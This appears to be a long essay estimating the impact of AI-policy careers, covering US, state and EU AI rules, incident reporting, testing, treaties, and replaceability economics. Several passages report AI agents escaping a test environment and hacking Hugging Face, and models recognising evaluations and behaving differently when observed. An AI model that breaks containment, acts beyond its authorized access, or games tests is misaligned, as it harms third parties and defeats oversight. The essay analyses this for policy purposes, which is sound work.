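Many political scientists have seen staff as extensions of the politicians they work for. Members hire them, set their pay and can fire them, so an aide who keeps pushing an unwelcome idea won't last. Some of Kao and Ji's own results support this view. Representatives account for most of the ideological difference between the parties, while staff mainly moderate the more extreme offices within each party.

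Party leaders also control which bills get a vote. According to 80,000 Hours, even a bill with majority support can stall for months or years if it doesn't fit the leadership's priorities. Companies have their own lobbyists and drafts. When the government does act, it is often because a crisis forced it to, so the staff in office at the time may get credit for a decision that almost anyone would have made.

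Even a crisis may not be enough to pass a bill that an office has already written. Moran introduced his reporting bill at the end of June 2026, about a month before OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October Irwin described the bill as the only one that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack, but it still had not become law.

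Someone who finds this convincing might put *i* at 0.5% instead of 5%, which would cut the estimate in the running example to about 83 lives. The best reply is that leaders decide whether there will be an AI law but rarely set its definitions and deadlines. A staffer who can't change whether there is a law may have a good chance of changing those details. But the higher *i* tends to come with a lower *r*, as with the reporting requirement discussed earlier.

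How much a staffer can change depends heavily on whether AI safety becomes a party issue. On questions that don't follow the usual left-right split, Kao and Ji attribute about 80% of the ideological differences between offices to staff. AI safety may still be one of those questions. Moran is considering a bill by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that draws on his own. But Irwin also reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump. If the parties settle into opposing positions on AI, members will need less advice about how to vote, and their staff will have fewer chances to change the result.

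## Whether policy changes lower catastrophic risk

Once someone has changed a rule, the new rule still has to make a catastrophe less likely. The running example assumes that it lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.9%. No study has measured this factor, *r*, for any AI policy. No ordinary study could, because a researcher would have to observe about 1.4 million worlds with the rule and as many without it to distinguish a 10% risk from a 9.9% risk by the usual statistical standards.

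We can still trace the steps by which a rule might prevent a disaster and ask whether each one holds. Events in 2026 provided a test. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

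### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Introduced June 2026, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Developers keep the ability to shut down their models, and the government can order them to use it | Introduced July 2026, not law |
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
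| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November, three representatives from both parties published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but its sponsors are still working on the text, according to *Jacobs,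 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Any bill will still have to survive a veto by President Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax" in September. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) gives the veto as a reason to expect light rules.

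### Reporting incidents

A reporting law can prevent a catastrophe only if a milder failure comes first. The developer has to notice that failure and have a duty to report it. Whoever receives the report has to understand it and act in time, and the action has to work. Suppose milder failures would precede 30% of possible catastrophes, developers would notice and have to report half of those failures, officials would act in time on a fifth of the reports, and a third of those actions would succeed. The law would then prevent 1% of catastrophes. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the running example, so a reporting law would have to be quite effective to achieve even that small reduction.

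The Hugging Face hack was the sort of warning these laws are meant to catch, but both detection and mandatory reporting failed. *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (FedScoop, 2026) quotes a letter in which ten House members pointed out that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had broken in. When OpenAI did find out, California's SB 53 did not require it to tell the state, because the law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The state said the hack fell below that threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

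SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a wider definition that included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This might have covered the hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed the original.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence the details of a bill, since whether the law applied to the first serious case depended on a few words. But a single clause accounts for only part of a law's effect. If a better definition raised the share of warnings that developers must report from a quarter to a half, it would account for half of the 0.1 points, and the estimate in the running example would fall from 825 expected lives to about 413.

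Someone also has to be able to act on a report. California's emergency office receives the reports under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to halt a model. The federal Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the trigger would include a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

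A shutdown order works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. It would not stop a model that anyone can download, or one that had copied itself to other computers. Companies can already switch off models on their own servers, so the bill would help most if a company wanted to keep a dangerous model running.

We should also ask what companies would report without the law. (This is separate from *c*, which concerns what another person would have done in the same job.) OpenAI announced the hack itself. By the end of September it had also sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some enforcement also happens under older laws. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI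 over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), although SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it.

If companies would have disclosed 80% of the useful warnings anyway, a reporting law adds only the other 20%, and the estimate in the running example falls to 165 lives. Nobody outside the companies knows the right percentage, because outsiders can't count the incidents that companies kept to themselves. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

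### Testing before release

A testing rule can prevent a catastrophe only if the testers look for the right danger and the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A bad result then has to stop or change the release. The rule also has to cover other developers, or a rival may release an equally dangerous model a few months later.

SB 53 lets AI companies decide which dangers to test for and what results are acceptable. They must publish these decisions in a framework, and they risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that the companies have most of the technical expertise and that the state can check their claims. The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and the European Commission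 can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

Companies may break even their own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that this may have broken SB 53. If the allegation is right, a legal duty was not enough to get the assessments published on time. But the duty gives the attorney general grounds to act, which a broken voluntary promise might not.

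Tests can also mislead, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could.

AI models can also do damage before release. The models that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had originally opposed. OpenAI would presumably take some of the required precautions anyway, so the change might mainly affect its competitors.

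Leading companies already test their models, and some have done more than any law required. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August 2026. OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A law requiring a pause after such a failure would have changed little in either case, except perhaps who decided when to restart.

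These pauses are weak evidence that companies would act safely without rules. They lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI chose when to end them. They also came while legislators were drafting bills and investigators were asking questions, so the threat of a law may have been part of the reason for them. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers agreed to independent audits under a White House framework that is not legally binding. Duball also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its policies. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, auditors under a voluntary arrangement see only what the company agrees to show them.

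### Agreeing on international limits

National rules don't solve what 80,000 Hours describes as a coordination problem. Each developer or country can get ahead by spending less on safety, even though all of them would be better off if none did. An agreement to limit the most dangerous AI could remove that incentive.

An international agreement to limit the most capable AI models would have to include every country able to build them and set the limit low enough to matter. Members would also need to detect cheating and be willing to punish it. Inspectors could look for large data centres, because training these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved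 about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a fixed cap on computing power was set, developers could stay within it and train models that would originally have needed eight times the cap.

No binding international limit on advanced AI exists. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that China and the United States each saw the other as the problem, and that any agreement might be superficial but could lead to something larger.

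An effective treaty would probably change companies' behaviour more than the other measures, because few companies would stop for years while their rivals carried on. It would also be much harder to influence. If a treaty halved a 10% risk, the reduction of five percentage points would be fifty times the *r* in the running example. But if one official's chance of making the difference were 0.1% instead of 5%, the expected value would be the same 825 lives.

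### Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and weapons treaties

The closest evidence comes from older dangerous technologies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Within two years NASA was running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

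Flying has since become far safer. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) calculates that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Incident reporting contributed to this, but so did better engines, navigation and training, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. NASA's system is also voluntary. Pilots use it partly because reporting an honest mistake can protect them from a penalty, so its success does not straightforwardly support compulsory reporting backed by fines.

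Nuclear power is a less encouraging example. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned that the same mistake could do serious damage elsewhere, but the people who received the warning did not pass it on to operators at other plants. Eighteen months later a similar sequence of events partly melted the reactor core at Three Mile Island.

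After that accident the industry set up its own inspection body. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with much of the improvement in American plants, including a steep fall in emergency shutdowns. A government regulator backed the inspectors, and the companies knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. AI companies may share that concern to some extent, but in the United States they have no comparable federal regulator.

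The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian firms that the state chose at random for inspection with similar firms that it did not choose. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms. This is causal evidence, which the aviation and nuclear histories cannot provide, but it concerns injuries that, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count.

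Treaties have a mixed record. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that countries that ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in them are more likely to join. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which, unlike the nuclear treaty, has no inspectors, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme.

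Some people want to copy these regimes directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI models, based on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, and independent examiners working inside the companies. The comparison is useful for designing an institution but is weak evidence that it would work. A reactor design stays much the same for decades, while the most capable AI models change every few months. AI models may also behave differently when they are being inspected, which reactors don't. Regulators learned from thousands of small failures and several large ones, whereas an AI catastrophe of the kind considered here could happen only once.

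### Gains that governments undo

A rule lowers risk only while it is in force. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices now start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment kept the rules for general-purpose models, which matter much more for catastrophic risk. But the delay took away sixteen months of effect from high-risk rules that people had spent years working on.

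The American state laws face a different threat, because Congress can override them. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, as Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Replacing state laws with a national one could lower or raise the risk, depending on which is stronger. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say it would let states go further.

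If a rule has a 10% chance of repeal at the end of each year, it will be in force for about 6.5 of the next ten years on average. If the danger is spread evenly over the decade, the estimate in the running example falls from 825 lives to about 540. Repeal matters less if the rule has already changed what companies do, since a company that has built a good testing team may keep it.

### Neither hopeless nor already solved

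80,000 Hours' condition that the problem be solvable, "but not too solvable", is a claim that extra effort makes the most difference when neither success nor failure is nearly certain. Similarly, a campaign volunteer is more useful in a close election than in a landslide for either side.

A common model of how effort affects the probability of catastrophe is an S-shaped curve, on which a little extra effort changes the probability in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same effort lowers the probability roughly 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Nobody knows whether AI risk follows such a curve, but its results at the extremes are more sensible than those from assuming that a policy always removes the same fraction of the risk.

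If the running example's figure of 825 lives is right for a 10% risk, the curve gives about 2,300 lives at a 50% risk, 11 at the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, and less than one at Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

### Four views of what would work

AEI and Ziosi et al. think modest rules can lead to better ones. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi et al. argue that acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, and note that New York and Illinois have already adopted laws like it. On this view, a first law's *r* includes part of the effect of later laws and the value of having officials who know how to test a model in a crisis. This depends on having enough time and on governments learning from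 warnings. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is a hopeful sign, but by December Congress had not acted on the same warning.

Others think reforms of this size hardly matter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than people, and that the first serious failure would leave no one to learn from it. They want an international halt. ControlAI's campaign for a ban on superintelligence rests on similar reasoning. If they are right, the *r* of a reporting law is close to zero unless the law makes a halt more likely. Their main disagreement with the incremental view is over whether survivable failures would give enough warning. The Hugging Face hack shows that at least some failures come early enough to survive, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a more capable model would avoid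 getting caught. The two programmes do not always conflict, because a treaty would need inspectors and testing methods that smaller laws could help create.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly however fast it improves. They think catastrophic scenarios rest on doubtful assumptions, and that restricting AI to a few approved companies would make society more fragile. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to limit harm from many sources, for example by strengthening cyber defences and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The breakouts of 2026 make it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative, but they don't refute the case for resilience, since Hugging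 Face would have benefited from better defences whether its attacker was a person or a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so they could support several of the rules above while assigning those rules a much smaller *r*.

Someone can also believe that government matters a great deal and still not know what it should do. 80,000 Hours lists aims such as preventing an arms race, stopping dangerous releases and slowing development when safety work falls behind, but acknowledges that it is considerably uncertain about the best approach. Suppose four proposals look equally good, but one would lower the risk by 0.1 points and the other three would do nothing. An official who picks one at random achieves a quarter as much on average, so the estimate falls from 825 lives to about 206. Someone who found out which proposal worked, and persuaded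 the official, would restore the full value. People who hold this view therefore have a reason to prefer jobs in policy research and model testing to campaigning for a particular bill, as long as they can get answers before the important decisions are made.

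## What would have happened otherwise

In the running example, half of the risk reduction would have happened even if the official had not taken the post. The other half is the counterfactual share, *c*, which depends on who would have held the post instead. The opportunity cost, *O*, depends on what the official would otherwise have done.

80,000 Hours used to explain counterfactual impact with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If that surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have performed most of the same operations. If the replacement would have saved 97 of the patients, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is three lives rather than the 100 it appears to be.

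A serious objection to policy careers is that someone else would have done the job almost as well. When a committee chair wants an aide for AI bills, somebody will take the job, and the runner-up is usually able too. Interviews are also an imperfect guide to who is better. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance, a candidate one standard deviation ahead at interview will on average be only half a standard deviation better at the job. In the Italian benefit offices that Fenizia studied, a gap of that size between managers changed output by about 5%. If AI policy is similar, the runner-up would have achieved 95% of what the person hired did, and the 825 expected lives in the running example fall to 83.

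In 2015, 80,000 Hours published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, in which its co-founder Benjamin Todd withdrew the strong version of the argument. He still thought that people achieve less by taking a job than they appear to, but no longer that their true impact is usually close to zero. Without them, the job might stay empty because the employer can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary. The first choice might be much better than the second, since many organisations find it very hard to hire. And the person who would have taken the job can now do good somewhere else.

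Todd apologised for the earlier version, which he feared had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. His reasons show that *c* varies from job to job and is hard to know, but not that it is large. He suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the applicant.

### How many jobs one more worker adds

The surgeon argument also assumes a fixed number of jobs. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn says the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find. Someone who joins a firm like that doesn't take anyone else's place. In a comment on the essay, Todd called Paul Christiano's analysis of replaceability the best attempt he knew of to model what happens in general.

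Most naively, a worker might claim credit for everything the job achieves. A more careful worker notices that a substitute would have done the same work, and counts only what the two would do differently, such as giving away part of the salary. But if every surgeon reasoned like this and left, there would be none, so each must have some effect on the total number of surgeons.

The next stage therefore treats the worker as a small addition to the supply of labour. Pay falls slightly, employers hire a little more, and some existing workers leave for other industries. Where workers can easily change industries, almost one leaves for each one who arrives, so the newcomer hardly changes the size of the industry. Those who leave then compete for jobs elsewhere and push others out. In a perfectly efficient market, the economy would end up with one more worker's worth of whatever employers were willing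 to pay for at the margin, whichever job the newcomer chose.

That conclusion fails if people care about more than pay. Someone who takes a job for the good it does slightly changes what the workforce is willing to work for, and therefore which work gets done. The effect is largest when few others would take the job for that reason.

The economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan concentrates on the labour-supply stage in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*. Higher pay attracts workers but deters employers from hiring. When one more person is willing to work, pay falls slightly and employers hire slightly more people. Employment rises by less than one job, because the lower pay sometimes drives another worker out.

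How much less depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If a 1% fall in pay makes employers hire 2% more people, the elasticity of demand is 2. The number of jobs that one entrant adds is

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With equal elasticities, the entrant adds half a job. The entrant adds a quarter of a job if workers are three times as responsive as employers, and three-quarters if employers are three times as responsive as workers. If 1,000 entrants would create 500 jobs between them, each creates half a job on average, even though no single entrant visibly moves the market.

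O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's answer for the surgeon depends on career stage. British medical schools have a nearly fixed number of places, so a new student adds roughly zero doctors. A qualified doctor who stays in medicine adds about 0.5 or 0.6 of a doctor. For charities the figure may be between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to do charity work don't leave when pay falls a little. For a very specialised employer that can't find enough suitable staff, the figure is close to 1.

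Nobody has measured these elasticities for AI policy, and estimates for other jobs vary. One study of nurses put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, while a later one put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, those figures imply that an extra nurse adds 0.2 to 0.9 jobs. Todd's range for ordinary job markets was 0.2 to 0.8.

In Congress, an extra applicant can change who holds the posts but probably has almost no effect on how many there are, because an office's staff limit and budget don't rise when more people apply. Think tanks and advocacy groups have more freedom to grow, and some may hire everyone good enough, as Kuhn thinks Jane Street does. A reader of his essay replied that such a firm will raise its hiring standard as more good people enter the industry, which offsets part of each newcomer's contribution.

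### Where the runner-up goes

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay by someone with a career in policy, gives an example with three charities. A software developer takes a job at the first, so the runner-up goes to the second, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That less skilled person takes a job at the third that would otherwise have gone to someone barely qualified, so all three charities end up with better staff.

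Suppose the person hired for a think-tank job achieves 100 units there, and the runner-up would have achieved 80. The runner-up goes to another organisation and achieves 80, where its next candidate would have achieved 65. That candidate moves to a third organisation and achieves 65 instead of 50, and the person who would have achieved 50 leaves the field. The gains of 20, 15 and 15 add up to 50, which is the difference between what the person who joined the field achieves and what the person who left would have achieved. If the last person had instead taken a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody would have left, and the total gain would have been 100.

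In practice, the chain of replacements often breaks. The runner-up might stay in their current job, or give up on policy after repeated rejections. 80,000 Hours notes that recruiters for AI safety organisations can help by referring second-place candidates to other employers.

Now add a 10% chance that the think tank would have found nobody suitable. In the other 90% of cases, the person gains 20 units over the runner-up, who adds 30 elsewhere. The expected impact is

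0.9 × (100 − 80 + 30) + 0.1 × 100 = 55

This makes *c* 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 in the running example, and raises the 825 lives to about 908. If the runner-up would have left the field at once, the 30 units are lost and the impact falls to 28. Raising the chance of an empty post from 10% to 20% adds only 5 units, while lowering the runner-up's output from 80 to 70 adds 9. An applicant who wants a better estimate should therefore first learn what they can about the other candidates.

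A vacancy might also be temporary. The essay describes an important job its author took that might otherwise have been vacant for a couple of months. Two months would be about 8% of a two-year stay, so filling the gap would bring little benefit unless a policy window opened during it.

### What the runner-up wants

Two equally able aides can use the same job differently. Suppose a committee aide can get two extra provisions into bills each year. One aide, worried about catastrophic risk, uses them for incident reporting and model testing, while another, without that worry, uses them for copyright and rural broadband. The second aide may do a great deal of good, but none of it makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Almost none of any risk reduction the first aide achieves would therefore have happened if the second had been hired instead.

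The surgeon example leaves out differences in priorities because both surgeons want the patient to live. According to 80,000 Hours, people in government who are worried about AI will work mostly with colleagues who have other priorities. The runner-up for an ordinary government post therefore probably has other priorities too.

A person's values can affect their work only so much. 80,000 Hours points out that White House staff have to advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them. If a member of Congress hires an AI specialist because they are already worried about AI, as Nathaniel Moran is, even an indifferent specialist will spend the week on AI safety. In its older guide to US AI policy, 80,000 Hours also admitted that it didn't know how much better an official's decisions would be if they cared more about long-term outcomes than a typical talented official does. Someone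 who cares about the risk but misjudges the remedy might do no better than someone who doesn't care.

If the runner-up is just as worried about AI, the person hired adds only what they do better at the job. But the displaced runner-up will probably look for other work that lowers the same risk, which makes the chain of replacements more valuable. If the runner-up is indifferent to AI risk, the direct effect of the hire is large, but the rest of the chain does almost nothing to reduce that risk.

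This affects the choice between routes into government. If a fellowship selects people for their concern about AI, the next applicant on the shortlist would probably have used the place in much the same way. Someone who wins an ordinary staff job over applicants with general political ambitions may have a larger *c*, even if the job has less to do with AI.

For people whose rivals for a job share their values, *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests looking for work that would otherwise go undone. A machine learning expert who accepts a government salary may be filling a gap. Someone who already holds a security clearance when a crisis starts may also be filling one, because normal hiring takes too long. After several years in one policy area, a civil servant can often make the case for a new piece of work and then be the obvious person to do it. The essay also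 recommends jobs that few people want, but advises applicants to find out why before they accept.

### Three posts compared

The table shows the worked example with different inputs for different posts. In every row, the person hired would achieve 100 units directly, and the last column gives the running example's result with the new *c*. All figures are illustrative.

| Post | Runner-up in the post | Runner-up's gain elsewhere | Chance of no suitable candidate | Impact | Expected lives |
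|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank job, as above | 80 | 30 | 10% | 55 | 908 |
| White House post, runner-up shares the concern | 95 | 10 | 0% | 15 | 248 |
| White House post, runner-up is indifferent | 40 | 0 | 0% | 60 | 990 |
| Fellowship that creates a new post | 80 | 30 | 40% | 70 | 1,155 |
| Unpopular agency job | 50 | 10 | 50% | 80 | 1,320 |

White House posts are among the hardest to get, and often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. The runner-up will be excellent too and probably already has a good job, so missing out on the post changes little about their work. If both candidates want the same things, most of the direct impact would have happened anyway. The estimate becomes four times as large if we change only the assumptions about the runner-up's values and what they would do elsewhere.

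A placement fellowship programme creates an extra post in the host office, so the fellow doesn't displace any of its staff. But if the fellow had turned the place down, the programme might have offered it to somebody else, so *c* isn't necessarily close to 1. The 40% in the table is the chance that the programme would have had nobody suitable to send, or that no office would have taken the substitute. For a programme with a strong reserve list, that chance is closer to zero and the impact falls to 50.

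The unpopular agency job has the highest share, but of a smaller amount of influence. If the job has only a tenth of the White House post's influence, an 80% share is worth 8 units, compared with 15 or 60. An empty post also helps an applicant only if the agency is willing and able to fill it. NIST's AI testing centre, for instance, was not hiring for any of its teams in September.

### Sharing the credit

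Replaceability compares one person with a substitute. A different problem arises when several people contribute to the same result. Suppose a reporting rule is worth 100 units, and passing it requires both a drafter who understands AI and a negotiator who can win over the committee. If either were missing, there would be no rule, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. Adding their impacts gives 200 units, twice the value of the rule.

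If instead either could have passed it alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they produced 100 units.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total among the contributors. His method credits each person with what their arrival adds when the contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This average is the person's Shapley value, and the values always add up to the total.

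Two people can arrive in two orders. If both are necessary, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each averages 50. If either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 50. The shares are unequal when the contributions are. Suppose the drafter alone could get a weak rule worth 40, the negotiator alone could get nothing, and together they could get a rule worth 100. The drafter adds 40 when first and 100 when second, for an average of 70. The negotiator adds nothing when first and 60 when second, for an average of 30.

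For career decisions, the best measure depends on what the other person will do. Suppose the rule is worth 100 units and needs both a drafter and a negotiator, each of whom could achieve 60 units in another job. If each assumes the other will take part, both compare 100 with 60 and join, and together they give up 120 units to gain 100. Using the Shapley value, each would compare 50 with 60 and decline. But if the negotiator already has the job and is certain to stay, the drafter can add 100 units by joining instead of 60 elsewhere, and the Shapley value would give the wrong answer.

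Counterfactual reasoning can also lead people to leave work that still needs someone to do it. When either of two people could get the rule passed alone, each might leave for a job worth 10 units, trusting the other to stay. If both leave, they gain 20 units in total but lose the 100 units the rule would have produced. People who work on the same bill can avoid both mistakes by telling one another their plans.

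A practical weakness of Shapley values is that the shares depend on who counts as a contributor. If the president's signature was also necessary, the drafter and the negotiator get 33 each instead of 50. Including the committee chair as well reduces their shares to 25 each. Calculating the shares also requires estimating what every possible combination of these people would have achieved, which is much harder than estimating what would have happened without one of them.

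The distinction matters most to funders. A fellow, the charity that placed them and the donor who paid for the placement might all have been necessary for an amendment to pass. Each could then truthfully report that the amendment would have failed without them, and a funder who added up these reports would count it three times. The running example uses counterfactual impact, so its 825 lives can't simply be added to the lives the official's mentor or funder would claim for the same decision.

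### Research and donations

Estimating opportunity cost requires the same care as estimating *c*, because the person would have been replaceable in the other job too. Suppose someone would achieve 100 units directly in a policy post and 120 in technical safety research. If 55% of the policy work depends on them and only 30% of the research does, they would add 55 units in the policy post and 36 in research. The 30% is the Pennsylvania student's assumption for a new safety researcher, and the figure could be much higher for a researcher with rare skills.

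The student's calculator also allows a rough comparison with the running example. A researcher saves about 3,400 expected lives out of a population of 90 billion, which is a risk reduction of roughly 0.04 in a million. The official lowers the risk by 2.5 in a million, over sixty times as much. Most of that gap comes from the assumed level of risk, which is 0.75% in the student's estimate and 10% in the running example. Using 10% for both leaves the official ahead by a factor of five. Making any one of the official's four factors ten times smaller would put the researcher ahead, so this comparison can't settle the choice for someone unless they are much better suited to one of the jobs.

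The alternative to one policy job may be another. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* reports a warning from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless. In a review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Dickens found that advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies implemented were neglected. This suggests that a think-tank analyst who moves into a legislative office may give up less than it seems, if they can do both jobs well.

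Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job to donate much of the extra income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* says it should be on the shortlist for some people, because someone who is much better at earning money than at policy may do more good by funding others' work. Todd kept part of his old argument here. Few people give away 30% or more of their income, so the donations would probably not have happened otherwise, while somebody else might have done the policy job.

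That is less true of donations to AI safety than it was in 2015. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risk in the next few years. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* predicts that much of the new money will take years to spend, because too few people are available to choose and oversee the grants. A smaller donor who funds a project that a large funder would have paid for anyway is replaceable in the same way as the surgeon, because the donation only frees the large funder's money for another grant, perhaps years later.

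Malaria charities don't have this problem to the same extent, so they remain the better comparison. Fortune (2026) reports base salaries of more than $400,000 at Anthropic. Someone who earned that much and gave away half would save about 50 lives a year at $4,000 each, and would match the running example's 825 lives in sixteen and a half years. Few people choosing a policy career could earn that much. Someone who could donate $20,000 a year would save 150 lives over thirty years, and subtracting these as the opportunity cost leaves 675.

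### Policy work at an AI company

Some people offered a policy job in Washington could also get one at an AI company. In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours preferred the company job because AI companies were likely to matter more to AI development in the near term and had fewer senior people, so each probably had more influence. It also expected company staff to learn more about AI, spend less time on unrelated issues to get promoted, and find it fairly easy to move into government later.

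The guide now sends readers to a newer one for up-to-date advice, and 80,000 Hours has become more cautious about the companies. Koehler (2024), introducing a revised version of its review of these jobs, attributed the change to events over the previous year. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and it had emerged that the company had used financial incentives to stop departing employees from criticising it. The review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), concludes that "it's complicated". It still regards some safety, security and governance roles as probably among the highest-impact jobs available. It recommends avoiding most other roles, which it says mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership.

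*Several promising software engineers have asked me* would advise against all of them. It argues that these companies' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe.

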